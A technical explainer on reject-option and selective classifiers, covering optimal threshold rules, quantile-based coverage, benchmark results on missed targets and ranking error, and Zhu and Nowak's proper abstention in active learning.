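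*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proved that the optimal system has the same form under a fixed penalty for each rejection, a cap on rejections or a cap on errors. It predicts the most likely class and applies one threshold to $e(x)$. The threshold rule is also optimal for any other fixed classifier. The system may need to choose at random which inputs to reject among those exactly at the threshold. For example, if a decision tree gives its lowest confidence score to 30% of inputs, a system that can reject at most 20% of inputs has to reject two thirds of that group at random. *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank* (2025) derives the same rule, including the random choice, for systems that decide which of two items should rank higher.

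### Ten inputs and a cap of 20%

Suppose a classifier gives ten inputs the confidences below, and these confidences are correct. The last column shows the selective error if the system accepts the input in that row and all those above it.

| Confidence | Chance of error | Selective error down to this input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.5% |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 2.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.8% |
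| 0.92 | 0.08 | 3.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 4.8% |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 6.3% |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 8.0% |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 10.4% |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 13.9% |

A cap of 20% allows two rejections. The system rejects the inputs at 0.55 and 0.70, which lowers the selective error from 13.9% to 8.0%. Any rejection cost between 0.20 and 0.30 would lead to the same decisions. If the real rejection cost is 0.12, the system should reject four inputs, but the cap allows only two. If the real cost is 0.35, only the input at 0.55 is worth rejecting, because rejecting the one at 0.70 prevents 0.30 expected errors and adds 0.35 to the loss.

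If the selective error is capped at 5% instead, the system can accept the first six inputs. Under Franc and colleagues' formula, it can also accept the seventh one time in ten, which brings the selective error to exactly 5%. The implied threshold for rejection is then a 15% chance of error, three times the target. A system that rejected every input with more than a 5% chance of error would accept only four.

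### Setting the threshold

Nobody knows $e(x)$ in practice, so the designer ranks inputs by a confidence score. To reach a coverage of $\omega$, the designer scores a held-out set and places the threshold at the $(1-\omega)$ quantile of the scores. With 500 held-out inputs and a 20% cap on rejections, the threshold is the 101st lowest score, and the system rejects any input that scores lower.

The quantile rule needs no labels and uses only the order of the scores, so it produces the intended rejection rate even for a network that label smoothing has made underconfident. Franc and colleagues call a score proper if it never ranks a riskier input as safer.

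Hendrickx and colleagues describe a version that ranks the training examples. This is riskier because networks are usually more confident on examples they were trained on, so the threshold ends up too high and the system rejects more new inputs than the cap allows.

Held-out data also give only an approximate match to the target rejection rate. With 500 held-out inputs, the long-run rejection rate has a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points around 20%, so a designer with a hard limit of 20% should aim for about 17%. Daily rates vary more. A clinic that receives 100 images a day and rejects 20% in the long run will reject more than 20 on about 44% of days.

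### Selective classification

Selective classification studies the trade-off between coverage and selective error. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener laid out its theory in 2010 for problems in which some available classifier is perfect. They sought the greatest coverage with no errors, and their learner answers only where all classifiers that fit the training data agree.

In 2017 Yonatan Geifman and El-Yaniv added a reject option to trained neural networks. Their algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR), uses labelled held-out data to find a threshold that keeps the selective error below a target with a chosen probability, while rejecting as little as possible. Their SelectiveNet, from 2019, instead trains the network for a particular coverage. Its loss is

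$$
L=\alpha\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(s,y)\,k]}{\mathbb{E}[k]}+w\max\big(0,\ \omega-\mathbb{E}[k]\big)^2\right)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(v,y)],
$$

where $\ell$ is cross-entropy, $s$ is the prediction, $k$ is a selection score between 0 and 1, and $v$ is the auxiliary output that learns from every example. The weights $\alpha$ and $w$ are constants.

The first term is the average loss on selected inputs. The second penalises coverage below the target, so at a target of 0.8 and a coverage of 0.7 the penalty is $0.01w$. Coverage above the target is not penalised, but rejecting the hardest inputs lowers the first term. Training therefore tends to push coverage down to the target even when few inputs are hard.

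### How often trained systems miss their target

Pugnana and colleagues tested 18 methods on 44 image and tabular datasets, with target coverages from 70% to 99%. They set each threshold on a tenth of the data and measured coverage on 100 random resamples of the test set. They counted a miss only when coverage was too low, meaning the system rejected too many samples.

On two-class datasets, the methods met the exact target between 40% and 57% of the time. The best method met it 89% of the time with a tolerance of one percentage point, and 98% of the time with a tolerance of two. With five points, two methods always met it. On datasets with more classes, the methods met the exact target between about 50% and 75% of the time. Four methods were always within two points, and all but two were always within five.

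Coverage is about as likely to land just below the target as just above it, so chance alone would produce misses of an exact target about half the time. Misses of more than ten points were rare. The quantile rule therefore controls the number of rejections well, at least when new inputs resemble the held-out ones.

Error targets were harder to meet. Pugnana and colleagues used SGR with a required confidence of 99.9%. Their strictest target was a tenth of the error rate of always guessing the most common class. At this target, an ensemble of networks that rejected inputs when its average top probability fell below a threshold accepted 48% of inputs, and its selective error averaged 0.32 times the target. It could usually have accepted more inputs and still met the target, so it rejected more than it needed to. Part of this excess is unavoidable, because such a strong guarantee from limited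 data requires a safety margin. Other methods exceeded the target, and the worst had a selective error that averaged almost three times the target.

### The right number of rejections, but the wrong inputs

A cap limits how many inputs the system rejects but doesn't control which ones. In the ten-input example, a rejector with a poor score might reject the inputs at 0.55 and 0.95. Coverage would still be 80%, but the selective error would be 11.1% instead of 8.0%. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) calls this difference the ranking error. At a fixed coverage, a system's accuracy falls short of a perfect rejector's by at most the sum of the ranking error, the label noise and the classifier's departure from the ideal one.

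The benchmark contains a clear case of poor ranking. Pugnana and colleagues divided each system's selective error by the error of always guessing the most common class on the same accepted inputs. On datasets with more than two classes, lowering the target coverage from 99% to 70% cut this ratio from 0.18 to 0.12 for the ensemble. The ratio stayed at 0.26 for a method by Franc and colleagues that trains a second model to predict the classifier's loss, so rejecting 29 more inputs per 100 brought no improvement by this measure. The method trains its classifier on only half the training data, which may explain the higher error but not the lack of improvement.

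SelectiveNet did significantly worse than the best methods at one or more coverages, whereas a plain threshold on the top class probability never did. SelectiveNet also rejected rare classes disproportionately. On seven two-class datasets with a rare class, at a target coverage of 70%, the rare class's share of accepted inputs averaged 0.375 times its share of all inputs. At that ratio and coverage, if the rare class makes up 20% of inputs, the system rejects about 74% of that class and 19% of the common one. Some of these rejections may be right, since rare classes are often harder, but a cap on the total rejection rate would not reveal the imbalance.

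Rejection methods can also accept unfamiliar inputs that they should reject. When Pugnana and colleagues tested image classifiers on pictures made of random pixels, no method rejected all of them on every dataset. Even with thresholds set to accept 70% of ordinary images, the best method accepted 15% of the random ones on average.

### When a cap becomes a quota

If rejections carry no penalty up to the cap, the best system normally rejects as many inputs as the cap allows, because rejecting the riskiest input it still accepts lowers the selective error unless all the accepted inputs are equally risky. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives the highest accuracy that any rejector could reach on accepted inputs when it accepts a share $\omega$ of all inputs. If the classifier is right on a share $A$ of all inputs, this limit is $A/\omega$, or 100% when $\omega$ is below $A$.

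A classifier that is 95% accurate makes five errors per 100 inputs, so a quota of 20 rejections must include at least 15 correct answers. Even if the rejector catches all five errors, the quota can lower the system loss only if the rejection cost is below 5/20, or 0.25, by the break-even test. If the rejector catches only three of the errors, the limit falls to 0.15.

A quota is even riskier when the expert can be wrong. In Li's test on clinical-trial questions, the system made more errors when it deferred a fifth of the questions than when it deferred none.

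The designer can avoid these forced rejections by keeping a price, even a rough one, alongside the cap. With a rejection cost of $c$ in the objective, the system rejects when

$$
e(x)>c+\mu ,
$$

and $\mu$ is zero unless the cap is too low for all the rejections that are worthwhile. A cap of this kind can only make the system reject less than Chow's rule would. For deferral, the system compares the expert's advantage with $c_0+\mu$, in the same way that post-hoc methods compare it with the fee.

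If the threshold stays fixed, the rejection rate falls when inputs become easier. If the designer instead resets the threshold by recomputing the quantile on each day's inputs, the rate stays at 20%, so on an easy day the system rejects inputs that it would have answered correctly.

### Abstaining only when sure

Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, took a different approach to needless rejection. Their learner may abstain on any number of inputs, but only when abstaining is clearly optimal, a property they call proper abstention. They studied two-class active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples a person should label.

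Let the rejection cost be $c=\tfrac12-\gamma$, and let $\eta(x)$ be the probability of class +1. Under Chow's rule, abstention is optimal when $\eta(x)$ is between $\tfrac12-\gamma$ and $\tfrac12+\gamma$. The learner doesn't know $\eta$, so it keeps a set of candidate functions whose squared error on the labels so far is close to the lowest. For each input, the lowest and highest predictions from these candidates form an interval. The learner abstains only if this whole interval lies within the optimal abstention range. Otherwise it answers with the class to which the best-fitting candidate gives the higher probability.

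With $\gamma=0.1$, the rejection cost is 0.4 and the zone runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Three inputs might then lead to these decisions:

| Interval for the probability of +1 | Decision | Label requested in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.58 | abstain | no |
| 0.45 to 0.70 | answer | yes |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | answer +1 | no |

The learner requests a label only for the second input, where the more likely class is still uncertain and abstention is not clearly right. By contrast, El-Yaniv and Wiener's learner rejects whenever the candidates disagree.

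With high probability, the true function $\eta$ stays among the candidates throughout training, so every interval contains the true probability. It follows that

$$
\{x:\text{the system abstains}\}\subseteq\{x:|\eta(x)-\tfrac12|\le\gamma\}.
$$

On each of these inputs, even the ideal classifier would be wrong with probability at least $c$, so the over-deferral part of the excess loss is zero, whether measured against the current predictor or the best possible one. *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) had already shown that abstention can greatly reduce the number of labels a learner needs, but Zhu and Nowak think it very unlikely that its method abstains properly. When no input lies in the zone, a proper learner never abstains, while the earlier result guarantees only that abstentions are few.

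Proper abstention doesn't prevent under-deferral, since even a system that never abstains satisfies it. If the true probability for the third input in the table is 0.58, answering has an expected loss of 0.42, which is higher than the loss of 0.40 from abstaining. Zhu and Nowak therefore also bound the system loss to within a chosen $\varepsilon$ above the error of the ideal classifier that always answers. The number of labels required grows with $1/\gamma^2$ but only with a power of the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$.

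A learner would need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels to come within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal classifier that may abstain, because it would have to distinguish probabilities just inside the zone from those just outside. For $\gamma=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the two label requirements are 100 and a million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The guarantee requires the set of candidate functions to contain the true $\eta$ and to have finite pseudo-dimension, a measure of flexibility, as linear functions of a fixed number of features do. Suppose the true probability on some group of images is 0.8, but every linear candidate that fits the data well gives between 0.48 and 0.53. The learner will abstain on the whole group, with a loss of 0.4 per image, when answering would have an expected loss of 0.2. More labels won't help, because the narrow interval comes from the limits of the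 candidates, not from a lack of data.

Zhu and Nowak relax this condition by requiring only that some candidate be within $\kappa$ of $\eta$ on every input, with $\kappa$ no larger than $\varepsilon$. The modified learner keeps that candidate in the set, so an abstention can add at most $\kappa$ of unnecessary loss. Their *Active Learning with Neural Networks* (2022) extends the bounds on error and the number of labels to neural networks, assuming that $\eta$ is smooth enough for a network of suitable size to approximate it. To defer to a fallible expert, the system would also need an interval for the expert's accuracy, and it would defer only if the expert's smallest plausible advantage over the model exceeded the fee.
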